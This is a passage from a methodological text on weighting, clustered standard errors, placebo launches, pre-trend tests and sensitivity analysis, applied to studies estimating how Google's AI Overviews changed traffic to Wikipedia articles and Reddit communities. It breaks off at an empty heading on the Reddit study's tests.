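Researchers often justify weights by saying that larger units give more reliable data. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, tested this on US laws that allowed one spouse to divorce without the other's consent. Earlier researchers had weighted states by population, partly to gain precision. Over the first eight years after a law took effect, the weighted estimates had standard errors about twice as large as the unweighted ones.

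Solon and colleagues explain this by splitting the random variation in a group's average into two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{J}$$

Here $J$ is the number of people in the group, $\sigma_u^2$ is variation between individuals, and $\sigma_c^2$ is variation that everyone in the group shares, such as a change in the state's economy. Averaging over a large group reduces individual variation but not shared variation. When shared variation dominates, a large state's average is hardly more reliable than a small one's, and weighting just concentrates the estimate on a few states.

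Wikipedia articles are probably similar. If readers arrived independently, traffic to an article with 628 visits a month would vary by about 4% from chance alone. A film release or an election can change traffic by far more, even on popular articles. Chance variation is a serious problem only for the smallest pages, such as one with 38 visits a month, where it is about 16%.

An analyst can check whether weights would help, and how strong they should be, by running the unweighted regression and then regressing its squared residuals on $1/J$. The intercept estimates $\sigma_c^2$ and the slope estimates $\sigma_u^2$.

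Weights can also correct a sample that over-represents some units. Solon and colleagues give the example of a US household survey that deliberately sampled extra poor families. Its raw data gave a 1967 poverty rate of 26%, compared with an official figure of 13%. Weighting each family by the inverse of its chance of selection lowered the estimate to 12%. The April Wikipedia sample over-represents popular articles, so the same correction would give those articles less weight to describe Wikipedia's typical article, whereas traffic weights give them more.

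### When weighting hides different effects

In the divorce study, weighted and unweighted estimates differed widely when the outcome was the divorce rate rather than its logarithm. Leaving out California, the most populous state, brought the weighted estimates closer to the unweighted ones. Solon and colleagues take such a gap as a sign that the effect varies between units or that the model is wrong, and they recommend publishing both estimates.

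They also warn that weighting by population does not generally produce the average effect in the population, because a regression also applies its own weights. A simple comparison of group averages is an exception, so the weights work as intended in the Wikipedia study's two-group design. In a pooled regression with several launch dates, they would combine with the hidden weights described in the section on launch waves.

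Even the right average may not apply to another website. The average loss in the ten-article example is 4.5%, but the owner of a site made up entirely of obscure pages should expect to lose 20%, and one whose traffic is split evenly between popular and obscure pages should expect to lose 11.5%. Owners can make this calculation from separate estimates for popular and obscure pages, but not from a single weighted average.

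A useful check for Wikipedia would be to drop the busiest 0.1%, 1% and 10% of articles in turn, then estimate the loss separately for groups of articles sorted by their traffic before the study window. Sorting articles by English traffic in the months just before the launch would put many articles at a temporary peak in the top group, which would then appear to lose the most regardless of the effect of AI Overviews.

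### Large and small Reddit communities

Zhang and colleagues published these checks for Reddit. They divided communities into four equal groups by number of subscribers in December 2023 and compared ordinary communities with adult ones within each group. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Subscribers | Extra comments per day | Gain in comments | 95% interval | Gain in commenters |
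|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 238 | 0.7 | 49% | 0% to 97% | 61% |
| 239 to 2,080 | 6.1 | 56% | 24% to 87% | 77% |
| 2,081 to 12,385 | 11.1 | 36% | 26% to 46% | 42% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | 10% | 8% to 13% | 9% |

The overall gain of 12.0% is close to the gain in the largest communities because those communities write roughly nine-tenths of the comments. A simple average of the four percentages is 38%, about three times the overall gain.

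The main result doesn't depend on a few extreme days. When Zhang and colleagues capped daily comments at the 99th percentile, the pre-launch average for ordinary communities fell by almost 30%, but the estimated gain was still 12.1%. Raising the minimum for inclusion from 10 posts a month to 50 removed more than half of the communities and lowered the estimated gain to 9.5%, which is consistent with small communities gaining proportionally more.

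Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews bring readers to small communities that ordinary search and Reddit's own recommendations would not have shown them. The difference between the largest group and the middle two is well beyond chance, but the peak in the second group could be due to chance, because its interval overlaps heavily with the intervals of the groups on either side.

Another explanation is that many of the small communities were young. A community with 500 subscribers and at least 10 posts in December 2023 may have been founded that autumn and still be growing. If ordinary communities tend to keep growing for longer after they are founded than adult ones do, a gap would open even if Google had no effect, and it would be largest in percentage terms among small communities. This could be tested by splitting the communities by age as well as size, or by repeating the size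 comparison with an artificial launch date in early 2024, when a gap among the small communities could not be due to the full launch.

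## Standard errors and clustering

The German sample in the October version of the Wikipedia study has about 13 million rows. A *standard error* estimates how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, and an estimate usually counts as significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. Under textbook formulas, the standard error shrinks as rows are added, so here almost any gap between English and German would look significant. But the rows largely contain the same information. An article that was popular in March is usually still popular in April, and a football tournament sends readers to thousands of articles in the same month.

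### How much information the rows hold

Two regressions in the April version show the size of the problem. In one, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that before the launch the average English article had 1,315 more daily views than the average comparison article, with a standard error of 87 that allows for related rows. In an appendix, they repeat the regression without the test weeks and get almost the same gap, 1,313, but with a standard error of about 5, which doesn't allow for related rows.

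The larger standard error, 87, is the credible one. The sample has about 7.6 million English rows from before the launch, with a standard deviation of 22,352 views. An average over $n$ independent rows has a standard error of $22{,}352/\sqrt{n}$, which equals 87 when $n$ is about 66,000. So the 7.6 million rows give about as much information about the average as 66,000 independent rows would, or about 1.3 rows for each of the 52,262 articles. Following an article for another month adds little information about how popular English articles are on average.

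The problem is smaller for the difference-in-differences term, because subtracting the earlier period removes each article's permanent popularity. In the same two regressions, the term's standard error is 11.5 with the allowance and 7.5 without it.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, give a standard formula for the inflation when rows come in equal-sized groups, or *clusters*:

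$$\text{true variance} = \text{textbook variance} \times \left(1 + \rho_\varepsilon\,\rho_W\,\frac{N}{C}\right)$$

Here $N/C$ is the number of rows per cluster, $\rho_\varepsilon$ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two rows in the same cluster, and $\rho_W$ is the same correlation for exposure. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 articles with 100 days each, a $\rho_\varepsilon$ of 0.5, and the same exposure in every row of an article, so that $\rho_W$ is 1. The variance is then about 51 times the textbook figure and the standard error about seven times, so the 100,000 rows carry about as much information as 2,000 independent rows.

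### Clustering by article and by date

Analysts usually use *clustered standard errors* instead of that formula, which needs one correlation that holds everywhere. Clustered standard errors let rows in the same cluster be related in any way. The calculation starts by multiplying each row's residual (the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained) by $\tilde{D}$, what remains of the exposure indicator after the fixed effects. A formula without clustering squares these products and adds them up, while the clustered formula adds the products within each cluster before squaring the totals.

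If an article has ten products of +5, the first method squares each product and then adds them, which gives 10 × 25 = 250. The second method adds the products and then squares the total, which gives 50² = 2,500. If half of the products are +5 and half are −5, the second method gives zero. So a cluster adds a lot of uncertainty only when its errors mostly have the same sign.

Articles are related through time and dates are related across articles, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cluster in both directions, using a method that Cameron, Gelbach and Miller published in 2011:

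$$V = V_{\text{article}} + V_{\text{date}} - V_{\text{article and date}}$$

The last term keeps rows that share both an article and a date from counting twice. In the April version, all language editions of an article belong to one cluster, because a film release or a death can raise traffic to the article in several languages.

Clustering by date still treats one day's shocks as unrelated to the next day's. The April version also has a weekly regression, which clusters by article and week. Its standard error is 141 views a week, or 20.1 a day, compared with 15.1 in the daily regression. If shocks lasted only a day, the two standard errors per day would be about equal. Traffic evidently has shocks that last longer, and their effects are easily confused with the effect of a launch, which starts on one date and stays in place.

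Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, measured how often difference-in-differences tests show effects that don't exist. They took the wages of American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 of the 50 states at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law in a randomly chosen year. They did this at least 200 times. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of these imaginary laws should appear to have an effect. With no correction, 67.5% did, and when they clustered standard errors by state-year cell, 44% still did. Shocks to wages lasted for years, with a correlation of 0.51 between neighbouring years. When the imaginary laws switched on and off at random instead of staying in force, the false-positive rate fell to 5%.

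Allowing errors to be correlated in any way over time within each state solved the problem with 50 states but worked less well with fewer. Of 65 published papers open to this problem, Bertrand and colleagues found only five that had tried to correct it.

Clustering also can't account for a wrong model. With two-way clustering, the levels regression in the April version gives a 95% interval of a 13.1% to 17.2% loss, while the Poisson regression on the same data gives 1.0% to 5.9%. The intervals don't overlap because they depend on different assumptions about what English traffic would have done without AI Overviews.

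### One exposed edition

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) advise clustering at the level where treatment is assigned. If a programme reaches whole villages, for example, a study of farmers should cluster by village, even if it has data on every farmer. In their example using US census data on 2.6 million people, exposure depends only on the state where a person lives, and clustering by state makes the standard error 26 times larger.

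Using larger clusters can make standard errors too large. The 2017 draft describes simulated data in which individuals were both sampled and exposed at random. The correct standard error was 0.004, and clustering raised it to 0.100. Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment assigned AI Overviews user by user, so it has 1,065 separate assignments.

Under this advice, the October version would have two clusters, the English and German editions, because its regression treats a whole edition as exposed or unexposed. But the regression fits the before and after averages of both editions exactly, just as it fitted the four numbers in the opening example. The products of residual and exposure therefore add up to exactly zero within each edition, and the clustered formula returns a standard error of zero. This zero reflects a lack of information about uncertainty. Abadie and colleagues' refined formulas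 don't help, because they need exposed and unexposed units within the same cluster.

The uncertainty that article clustering leaves out is easy to write down. Suppose that each edition has a lasting shift in readership of its own, $\eta$, for reasons unrelated to AI. In logarithms, the estimate against German is

$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{DE}} = \tau + \eta_{\text{EN}} - \eta_{\text{DE}} + \text{article noise}$$

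Adding articles shrinks the last term but does not change the two shifts. The October regression would therefore have a small standard error even if the entire loss came from the English shift. The coefficient against German is −0.0561, which would not be significant even with infinitely many articles if lasting shifts typically moved the gap between the two editions by about 3%.

Sample size therefore depends on which kind of chance event the analyst has in mind:

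| Unit | Number in the German sample | Chance events that average out over it |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 12,998,102 | An odd count for one article in one month |
| Articles | 499,927 | News about a single subject |
| Months | 13 | An event that draws English readers for a month |
| Editions | 2 | Lasting shifts in one edition, but two are too few to average |

Standard errors clustered by article measure only how much the estimate would vary across different draws of articles from the same editions in the same months. That variation has little bearing here, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used every matched article that met their traffic rule rather than a sample.

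### Only thirteen months

Clustering by month accounts for some edition-wide shocks. If the Olympics draw readers to English articles in August but not in September, the August residuals move together, and the standard error grows. But the October version has only 13 months, five of them before the launch, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Using the stricter threshold for 13 clusters, 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96, corrects only part of the problem.

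Shocks that last for several months are a bigger problem. Suppose the gap between English and German varies with a standard deviation of 2% and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months. Comparing the last eight months with the first five then gives an estimate whose true standard error is 1.75 percentage points. A formula that treats the months as independent would give about 0.7, because a slow drift looks like a stable level within each period. An estimate of 2 percentage points would then appear to be almost three standard errors from zero, although chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

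### Whether agreement between comparisons helps

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's answer is that two separately built comparisons, with German and with French, give similar results. The agreement is real, but it tests only part of the problem. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives, apart from article noise,

$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{DE}} - \hat{\beta}_{\text{FR}} = \eta_{\text{FR}} - \eta_{\text{DE}}$$

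A change specific to English readers would enter both estimates in full and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The estimates would therefore agree just as closely if that change had caused the entire loss. Their close agreement shows only that German and French readership moved alike.

Even under generous assumptions, the agreement between the German and French coefficients is weak evidence. The coefficients are −0.0561 and −0.0494, a difference of 0.0067. If the two editions are independent draws and English readership is exactly as variable as theirs, the estimated standard deviation of an edition's own shift is 0.0067/√2, or 0.0047. The standard error for comparing English with the average of the other two is then 0.0047 × √1.5, or 0.0058.

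The average coefficient, −0.0527, is nine times its standard error. But with only two comparison editions, the standard deviation is estimated from a single difference, and the threshold for a 5% test rises from about 2 standard errors to 12.7. The p-value is 7%, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 12% to a gain of 2%. The German and French editions are probably not independent, so the true interval is probably wider. Adding the Japanese comparison, which covers fewer months after the launch, lowers the ratio of estimate to standard error from 9 to 1.1.

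### Two kinds of Reddit community

The Reddit study clusters its standard errors by community, which gives 105,012 clusters. The estimated gain of 12.6 comments a day has a standard error of 1.2, which puts it about ten standard errors from zero, but a single Google rule determines exposure.

Clustering by community treats shocks to the 34,329 adult communities as independent, but many shocks hit adult content as a class, such as age checks or a change in how Google ranks it. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the community is the unit of assignment, because Google's rule applies to each community according to its own content. That would be right if communities received their labels at random, but the label follows the content.

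The gain would be on the edge of significance if class-wide shocks typically moved the gap between the two classes by 6.3 comments a day, about 6% of ordinary communities' earlier activity. The total standard error would then be $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 6.3^2}$, or 6.4. A class-wide shift of that size is plausible, since adult communities' activity fell by 10.7% over the study.

Zhang and colleagues could measure shocks to whole classes of community by sorting ordinary communities into, say, 30 subjects, such as cooking, football and video games, and estimating how far each subject moved relative to the others after August 2024. AI Overviews can cite communities in every subject, so the spread of those estimates would indicate how far classes of community drift apart for other reasons. It would somewhat overstate that drift, since AI Overviews may help some subjects more than others.

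The newspapers in Zhao and Berman's study each decided separately whether to block AI crawlers. Their 24 decisions give much more independent variation in exposure than the one rule that covers 105,012 communities.

### Placebo launches in other editions

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and most of them could show how much an edition's traffic moves without AI Overviews. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002), in the working-paper version of their study, proposed using the estimated effects of imaginary laws as the yardstick for a real one, and found that this works whatever the sample size. For the October design, the procedure would be:

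1. List the editions whose readers had no AI Overviews before 2025.
2. Pretend that one of them got the feature in May 2024, and estimate the "effect" against the other unexposed editions with the same Poisson regression and the same rule for choosing articles.
3. Repeat this for every unexposed edition.
4. Estimate the real effect for English against all of them, and rank it among the placebo effects by size.

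If English is no different from the other editions, its effect is equally likely to take any rank. With $N$ editions, including English, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/N$, and a 5% test needs at least 20 editions. The EU's 24 official languages provide just enough. Dropping Spanish and Portuguese, which have many readers elsewhere, and Irish and Maltese, whose editions are tiny, leaves 20, including English. The test would then reject only if the English effect were the largest of the 20.

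The April data have five editions, so the smallest possible p-value is 20%. In percentage terms, English traffic fell less than Hindi or Indonesian and more than Portuguese or Japanese, so its decline ranks third of five, which gives a p-value of 60%. The ranking has to use percentages because the largest edition would rank first in raw counts almost regardless of the cause.

Wikimedia publishes clickstream files for only about a dozen languages, so the full test with 20 editions would need page views or the newer counts of search referrals for whole editions.

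Editions also differ in size. A single popular article can change traffic by a much larger percentage in the Latvian edition than in the English one, so including small editions widens the spread of the placebo effects and makes a real English effect harder to detect. Analysts can estimate how the spread falls with size and rescale each placebo effect. They can't fix the other weakness, that Google didn't choose its first market at random. The English edition may have had an unusual year in 2024, and analysts couldn't tell how unusual from the placebo editions.

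### Methods for few treated groups

Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber published a related method in 2011 for studies with few treated groups and many untreated ones. In such studies, the estimate equals the true effect plus the treated group's own shock, which more data on that group will not average away. The untreated groups show how large such shocks tend to be, provided that their shocks follow the same distribution. The analyst removes the changes common to all groups, collects the remaining changes in the untreated groups, and subtracts their range from the estimate to get a confidence interval.

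For instance, suppose the middle 95% of changes in 40 unexposed editions lay between −6% and +5%. An estimate of −5.5% for the English edition could then combine a true effect of −10.5% with a shock of +5%, or a true effect of +0.5% with a shock of −6%, so the interval runs from −10.5% to +0.5%. This interval is more useful than a ranking, which gives only a p-value, to a website owner who wants to know how large the loss could be.

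The *wild bootstrap* is commonly used when there are few clusters. The analyst fits the model assuming the product had no effect, then creates artificial data by flipping the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters. Repeating this thousands of times and re-estimating the effect each time shows how often chance would give a result as extreme as the real one.

The wild bootstrap works poorly when only one edition is exposed. With $G$ clusters there are only $2^G$ patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives a result of the same size, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^{G-1}$, or 50% with two editions and 6.25% with five. Adding unexposed editions solves this, but the test remains unreliable. If the analyst imposes the null hypothesis of no effect, the English residuals contain most of the estimated loss, so every artificial dataset has an "effect" about as large as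 the real one, positive or negative, and the test almost never rejects. If the analyst instead estimates the effect, the English residuals cancel out, the artificial data contain no English-wide shocks, and the test rejects far too often. The wild bootstrap suits the 13 months of the October version better, with five on one side of the launch and eight on the other, but it still treats the months as independent.

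### One number per edition

The simplest approach Bertrand and colleagues tested is to average each group's data before and after the event and run the comparison on those averages. It worked with as few as ten states, as long as the test used a threshold suited to the number of states. The millions of rows then only help measure each edition's change accurately.

Applying this to the April data leaves five changes in log views, one per edition. English traffic fell by 0.18, and the other four editions fell by an average of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.19. English traffic therefore fell by 0.07 less than the comparison average, with a standard error of 0.21. The 95% interval runs from a 45% loss to a gain of more than 100%. This interval is too wide to help estimate the effect of AI Overviews, but it accurately reflects how little information five such different editions provide when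 each counts as one observation.

More comparison editions would narrow it only up to a point. If an edition's own changes have a standard deviation $s$, then comparing $k$ exposed editions with $m$ unexposed ones gives a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 3%, which is plausible for large European editions but unmeasured. Comparing English alone with 20 unexposed editions then gives a standard error of 3.1%, and adding more unexposed editions can't bring it below 3%. The October estimate of about 5% would not be statistically significant.

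Adding exposed editions helps much more. With five, the standard error drops to 1.5%. Google's August 2024 launch exposed many readers of the Japanese, Hindi, Indonesian and Portuguese editions, so data exist for four more, but the estimate would then average over five languages and several stages of the rollout.

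## Testing for different trends before the launch

Standard errors clustered by article don't account for a slow drift between English and German readership. If the drift began before the launch, it should be visible in the pre-launch data. Analysts look for such a drift by fitting a trend to the gap between the groups, estimating the gap separately for each period, or rerunning the analysis with a false, earlier launch date. Most of the tests in the Wikipedia and Reddit studies pass, but this is weaker evidence against a drift than it seems.

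### A straight-line trend

The simplest test uses only pre-launch data and estimates whether the gap between the groups grows or shrinks at a steady rate:

$$Y_{ilt} = \alpha_{il} + \delta_t + \eta\,(\text{English}_l \times t) + \varepsilon_{ilt}$$

Here $Y_{ilt}$ is the number of views of article $i$ in language $l$ on day $t$, $\alpha_{il}$ and $\delta_t$ are article-by-language and day fixed effects, and $\eta$ is the daily change in English views relative to the comparison editions. If the groups moved in parallel before the launch, $\eta$ is zero.

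In the April version, $\eta$ is −0.497 views a day, with a p-value of 0.068. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan call this estimate small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A drift of half a view a day is small for an article with 1,458 daily views, but it accumulates over time. The periods before and after the treatment date each last 146 days, so their midpoints are 146 days apart. If the drift had continued, English articles would have lost about 0.497 × 146 = 73 views a day without any AI product, a third of the estimated effect of 220.5. The 95% confidence interval for $\eta$ runs from −1.03 to +0.03. At the lower limit, the drift would account for 150 views a day, or about two-thirds of the effect.

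The p-value is a poor guide here because the test is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.27 views a day, so it would detect a true drift of 0.497 only about 45% of the time.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tried a stricter sample of 5,187 articles, partly to be more confident about parallel trends. The drift in that sample is −3.84 views a day, again just short of significance. Over 146 days, that adds up to 560 views, or 41% of the estimated loss of 1,364 views for those articles, so the stricter sample didn't reduce the problem.

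*Testing for equivalence of pre trends in Difference in Differences estimation* (2023) proposes an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the trends were similar. The analyst decides how large a pre-launch difference would be negligible, and the test passes only if the data show that the real difference is smaller. In the most common form, the 90% confidence interval has to lie within the negligible range. The interval for the April slope runs from −0.94 to −0.05 views a day, so the test would pass only if the analyst treated a drift of 0.94 views a day as negligible. A drift that large would produce 62% of the estimated effect.

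The October version uses monthly data and a Poisson regression, and its slopes against German and French are near zero. The midpoints of its two periods are 6.5 months apart, so a drift of 0.86% a month would produce the whole loss estimated against German. The same test for the Japanese comparison has a standard error of 0.49% a month. A test with that precision would detect a drift of 0.86% a month only about two times in five.

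### Event studies and the reference day

A drift needn't follow a straight line, so analysts also run an event study:

$$Y_{ilt} = \alpha_{il} + \delta_t + \sum_{k \neq k_0} \beta_k\,\big(\text{English}_l \times \mathbf{1}[t - t^* = k]\big) + \varepsilon_{ilt}$$

The launch date is $t^*$, and $k$ counts days from it. The regression leaves out one pre-launch day, $k_0$, as the reference. Each $\beta_k$ is the gap between English and the comparison editions on day $k$ minus the gap on the reference day. The pre-launch coefficients should be close to zero.

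Some of the 145 daily pre-launch coefficients in the April version are significantly different from zero. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge this as evidence against strictly parallel trends, but point out that daily coefficients are noisy. About seven of the 145 would be significant by chance.

The post-launch coefficients are harder to explain. They average −57.8 views a day, with a 95% interval from −72.2 to −43.4, while the pooled regression on the same data gives −220.5. The reference day can cause a discrepancy like this. The pooled regression compares the post-launch period with the whole pre-launch period, whereas the event study compares it with a single day. When the data are complete, the two are related by

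$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = \bar{\beta}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\beta}_{\text{before}}$$

For this to hold, the pre-launch coefficients must average about +163, which means that English articles' lead over the other editions was about 163 views, or an eighth, smaller on the reference day than it usually was before the launch. Unusually low traffic on English Wikipedia that day could account for the difference. Any chance movement on the reference day shifts all the other coefficients by the same amount. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the pre-launch average from every coefficient or by using a longer reference period.

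The reference day may not be the whole explanation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also fitted a line to the 145 pre-launch coefficients, and it lies below zero throughout, which is hard to reconcile with an average of +163. They used generalised least squares, which gives days unequal weights, and this might explain some of the conflict.

The slope of that line is +0.491 views a day, nearly the same size as the −0.497 from the first test but with the opposite sign. The true loss would be about 148 views a day if the first trend had continued after the launch, and about 292 if the second had. Neither slope is significant, so we can't tell from the pre-launch data which figure is closer.

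The October version's event study uses monthly periods, with April 2024 as the reference month. Averaging over a month removes most of the daily noise, but an unusual April would still shift every coefficient.

### Placebo launches and extended lines

A *placebo launch* can also be a fake launch date assigned to the treated group before its real one. In the October version, a placebo launch in March 2024 showed no significant fall in English traffic.

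The placebo test can miss a drift large enough to bias the main estimate. With five pre-launch months, it compares December through February with March and April. The midpoints of these two periods are 2.5 months apart, compared with 6.5 months in the main estimate. A steady drift large enough to create the entire 5.45% loss would therefore appear in the placebo as a loss of only about 2.2%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also fitted a line to the monthly coefficients before the launch and extended it to December 2024. They used this line, instead of assuming parallel trends, to estimate how English traffic would have changed without the launch. In the French comparison the line slopes upward, meaning that English was gaining on French before the launch. If that trend would have continued without the launch, the true loss is larger than the parallel-trends estimate.

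This counts against the worry that English was already declining, but the correction is imprecise because the line is fitted to five months and extrapolated over eight. The average post-launch month is 4.5 months after April, so an error of 0.5 percentage points in the monthly slope changes the corrected estimate by more than 2 points.

The Japanese comparison is a useful trial of all these tests because different school calendars probably make its estimate of 16.53% far too high. It passes the straight-line test, with an insignificant slope of −0.2% a month. It fails the extended-line test, which uses the same five months but requires the line to pass through April. That slope is −0.5% or −0.7% a month, depending on how the months are weighted, and is significant either way.

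After correcting for the extended trend line, the estimated loss is still more than 14%. If the true loss is near 5%, as the German and French comparisons suggest, the correction removed about a tenth of the error. School terms start and end on particular dates, which can't be predicted from a line fitted to the winter data.

### Why passing a test proves little

The documentation of did, a software package for these designs, warns that parallel movement before treatment doesn't show whether it continues afterwards. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) shows that tests for different trends before treatment are also weak at detecting them. Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and was able to analyse 12 of them. None of the 12 discussed how large a trend its test could rule out.

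For each paper, Roth calculated the steady drift that the usual test, which looks for any significant pre-launch coefficient, would miss half the time. In the worst case, that drift produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Even drifts that the test would catch 80% of the time often produced biases about as large as the published effects.

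The simplest case has one month before the reference month and one after it. A steady drift moves both months' coefficients equally far from the reference, in opposite directions. If the two coefficients are equally precise, the drift is as likely to produce a significant coefficient in the earlier month as in the later one. So if the pre-launch test misses the drift half of the time, a product with no effect will appear to have a significant effect half of the time, ten times as often as it should at the 5% level.

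Reporting only the studies that pass the test can make this worse. Suppose English traffic is drifting down relative to German, so its lead should be larger in the month before the reference month. A study often passes because English traffic happened to be high in the reference month, which hides the decline. The high reference month also makes every later month look worse, so the apparent loss grows.

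In the two-month case, this extra bias is 20% of the original if each coefficient has a standard error of 1, any two have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the reference month, and the drift moves each by 1.96. The bias then averages 1.96 across all studies and 2.36 among those that pass the test. In Roth's simulations, the extra bias in the average post-launch effect reached 48% of the original bias. If parallel trends holds, passing the test adds no bias.

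Testing still screens out some biased studies, and Roth shows that it can either raise or lower the average bias in published work. Suppose half of all studies have the drift in the example and the other half have none. The test rejects 50% of the biased studies and 5% of the unbiased ones, which lowers the biased share from 50% to 34%. Because the remaining biased studies have 20% more bias, the average bias in published work falls by only about 17%. A test that rejected only 10% of biased studies would hardly reduce the average bias.

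### How large a departure the result survives

Another approach is to accept that trends may not be parallel and calculate how far they could diverge before the conclusion changes. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) does this by limiting how much the divergence after the launch can differ from the divergence before it. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have opened between the groups by period $t$ without the product, measured from the reference period, $t = 0$, and let $\Delta_t = \delta_t - \delta_{t-1}$ be its change since the previous period. The method offers two main ways to limit the post-launch divergence.

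The *relative magnitudes* restriction assumes that the gap changes from one period to the next by at most $\bar{M}$ times its largest pre-launch change:

$$|\Delta_t| \le \bar{M}\,\max_{s \le 0} |\Delta_s| \quad \text{whenever } t > 0$$

With $\bar{M} = 0$, parallel trends must hold exactly after the launch. With $\bar{M} = 1$, each later violation can be as large as the largest one before the launch. The analyst raises $\bar{M}$ and recalculates the confidence interval, which widens each time. The largest $\bar{M}$ at which the interval still excludes zero is the *breakdown value*.

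The *smoothness* restriction starts from the pre-launch trend and limits how quickly it can bend:

$$|\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t| \le M$$

Setting $M = 0$ assumes that the pre-launch line continues exactly, as in the extended-line test. The October estimate against German would be sensitive to small changes in slope even if the pre-launch line were flat and measured without error. If the slope became steeper by 0.37 percentage points every month, the average departure from the line over eight months would be 15 × 0.37, or 5.6%, which is as large as the whole estimated effect.

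Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied the relative magnitudes restriction to the October data. The loss remains significant up to an $\bar{M}$ of 0.40 in the German comparison and 0.35 in the French one. They interpret these values as evidence of considerable robustness.

These breakdown values are low by the usual standard. moderndid's software guide, *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, describes an $\bar{M}$ of 1 as a natural benchmark when disturbances after treatment are similar in size to those before it. According to the *Sensitivity Analysis* documentation for another package, fect, reversing a convincing result should take departures substantially larger than any seen before treatment. In a Medicaid example from the documentation for HonestDiD, Rambachan and Roth's own software, the effect of the expansions on insurance coverage survives up to an $\bar{M}$ of about 2. In the Wikipedia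 study, departures less than half as large as the biggest pre-launch change would make the result insignificant.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's reading has some merit, because the restriction lets departures from parallel trends accumulate. Let $D$ be the largest monthly change in the gap before the launch. If the gap moves by $\bar{M}D$ in the same direction every month after the launch, its average departure over eight months is $4.5\,\bar{M}D$. At a breakdown value of 0.40, this average is $1.8D$. It can't exceed the estimated effect of 5.6%, so $D$ is at most about 3%. The French figures give the same limit. With $D$ at 3%, setting $\bar{M}$ to 1 allows the English edition to lose 3% relative to the German one every month until December, which most people would consider unrealistically pessimistic.

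However, much milder departures would also undo the result. If English readership fell by 3% relative to German in May for an unrelated reason and stayed lower, the estimated loss due to AI Overviews would shrink from about 5.5% to about 2.5%. A second shift of that size early in the summer would remove most of the rest. The benchmark $D$ also comes from only four month-to-month changes, all between December and April, and would probably be larger if the data covered a full year.

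The Japanese comparison does better on this test than the others. Its intervals exclude zero at every value Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried, up to 0.5. It is the least credible of the three estimates, but it looks the most robust because its effect is three times as large and the trends had only three months to diverge. Sensitivity analysis measures later departures from parallel trends against earlier ones, so it can't detect a disturbance that occurs only in summer.

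### School terms and holidays

The month constants in the October regression can't remove a difference between the English and German seasons. Let $g(c)$ be the usual gap in log traffic between the two editions in calendar month $c$, apart from any long-run trend. The estimate then includes

$$\hat{\beta} = \beta + \bar{g}(\text{May–December}) - \bar{g}(\text{December–April})$$

Every pre-launch test uses data from December to April. If the gap between the treated and comparison platforms is stable in those months but widens each June, all the tests will pass and the estimate will still be wrong.

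American schools typically close between late May and mid-June, while German schools close between late June and late July, depending on the state. Suppose that English traffic is 15% lower in June, July and August, and German traffic is 15% lower only in July and August. From May to December, English traffic then averages 94.4% of its normal level and German traffic 96.25%. The regression estimate would be a 1.9% loss, more than a third of the published effect, even though the gap between the two was constant before the launch.

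A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues for long pre-launch periods because they give a difference in trends more time to appear. For Wikipedia, the pre-launch period would also have to include at least one earlier summer.

The most direct check is a *prior-year placebo*. The analyst runs the same regression on December 2022 to December 2023, with a fake launch in May 2023. Wikimedia published the same monthly files for that period. If English search traffic fell by 4% relative to German after the fake launch, most of the October estimate would be seasonal. If it didn't fall, seasonal differences would be an unlikely explanation for the October estimate.

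Subtracting the placebo from the real estimate gives a *triple difference*. It compares the change in English traffic with the change in German traffic, and then compares that difference with the one from the year before:

$$e^{\beta_{\text{triple}}} = \frac{(E_1/E_0)\,/\,(G_1/G_0) \text{ in 2024}}{(E_1/E_0)\,/\,(G_1/G_0) \text{ in 2023}}$$

$E$ and $G$ are average English and German visits in the months before (subscript 0) and after (subscript 1) the real or fake launch. Any seasonal gap that repeats each year cancels out. A loss of 5.45% in 2024 and a placebo loss of 3% in 2023 would leave a loss of about 2.5%.

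Subtracting the earlier year also adds that year's chance events to the estimate. If lasting shifts typically move the gap by 3% in each year, the difference between two years' shifts is typically 4.2%. Averaging four earlier years instead of using one lowers this to about 3.4%. Events that don't repeat every year, such as the 2024 European football championship and the US election, stay in the estimate. And 2023 wasn't free of AI products, since people were taking up ChatGPT, possibly at different rates in the two countries.

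The October data include December twice, so they already allow a small version of this check. Comparing the English–German gap in December 2024 with the gap in December 2023 removes the seasonal difference. The comparison uses only one month from each year, so a big news story in either December could distort it.

Another possible third difference is between visits to the same articles from search engines and from other websites. School holidays would probably reduce both. AI Overviews may also have cut traffic to those other websites, and so their clicks to Wikipedia, but that would only make the estimated loss too small. A larger fall in search visits would therefore be strong evidence against a purely seasonal explanation, but finding no difference would be hard to interpret.

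### The Reddit study's tests

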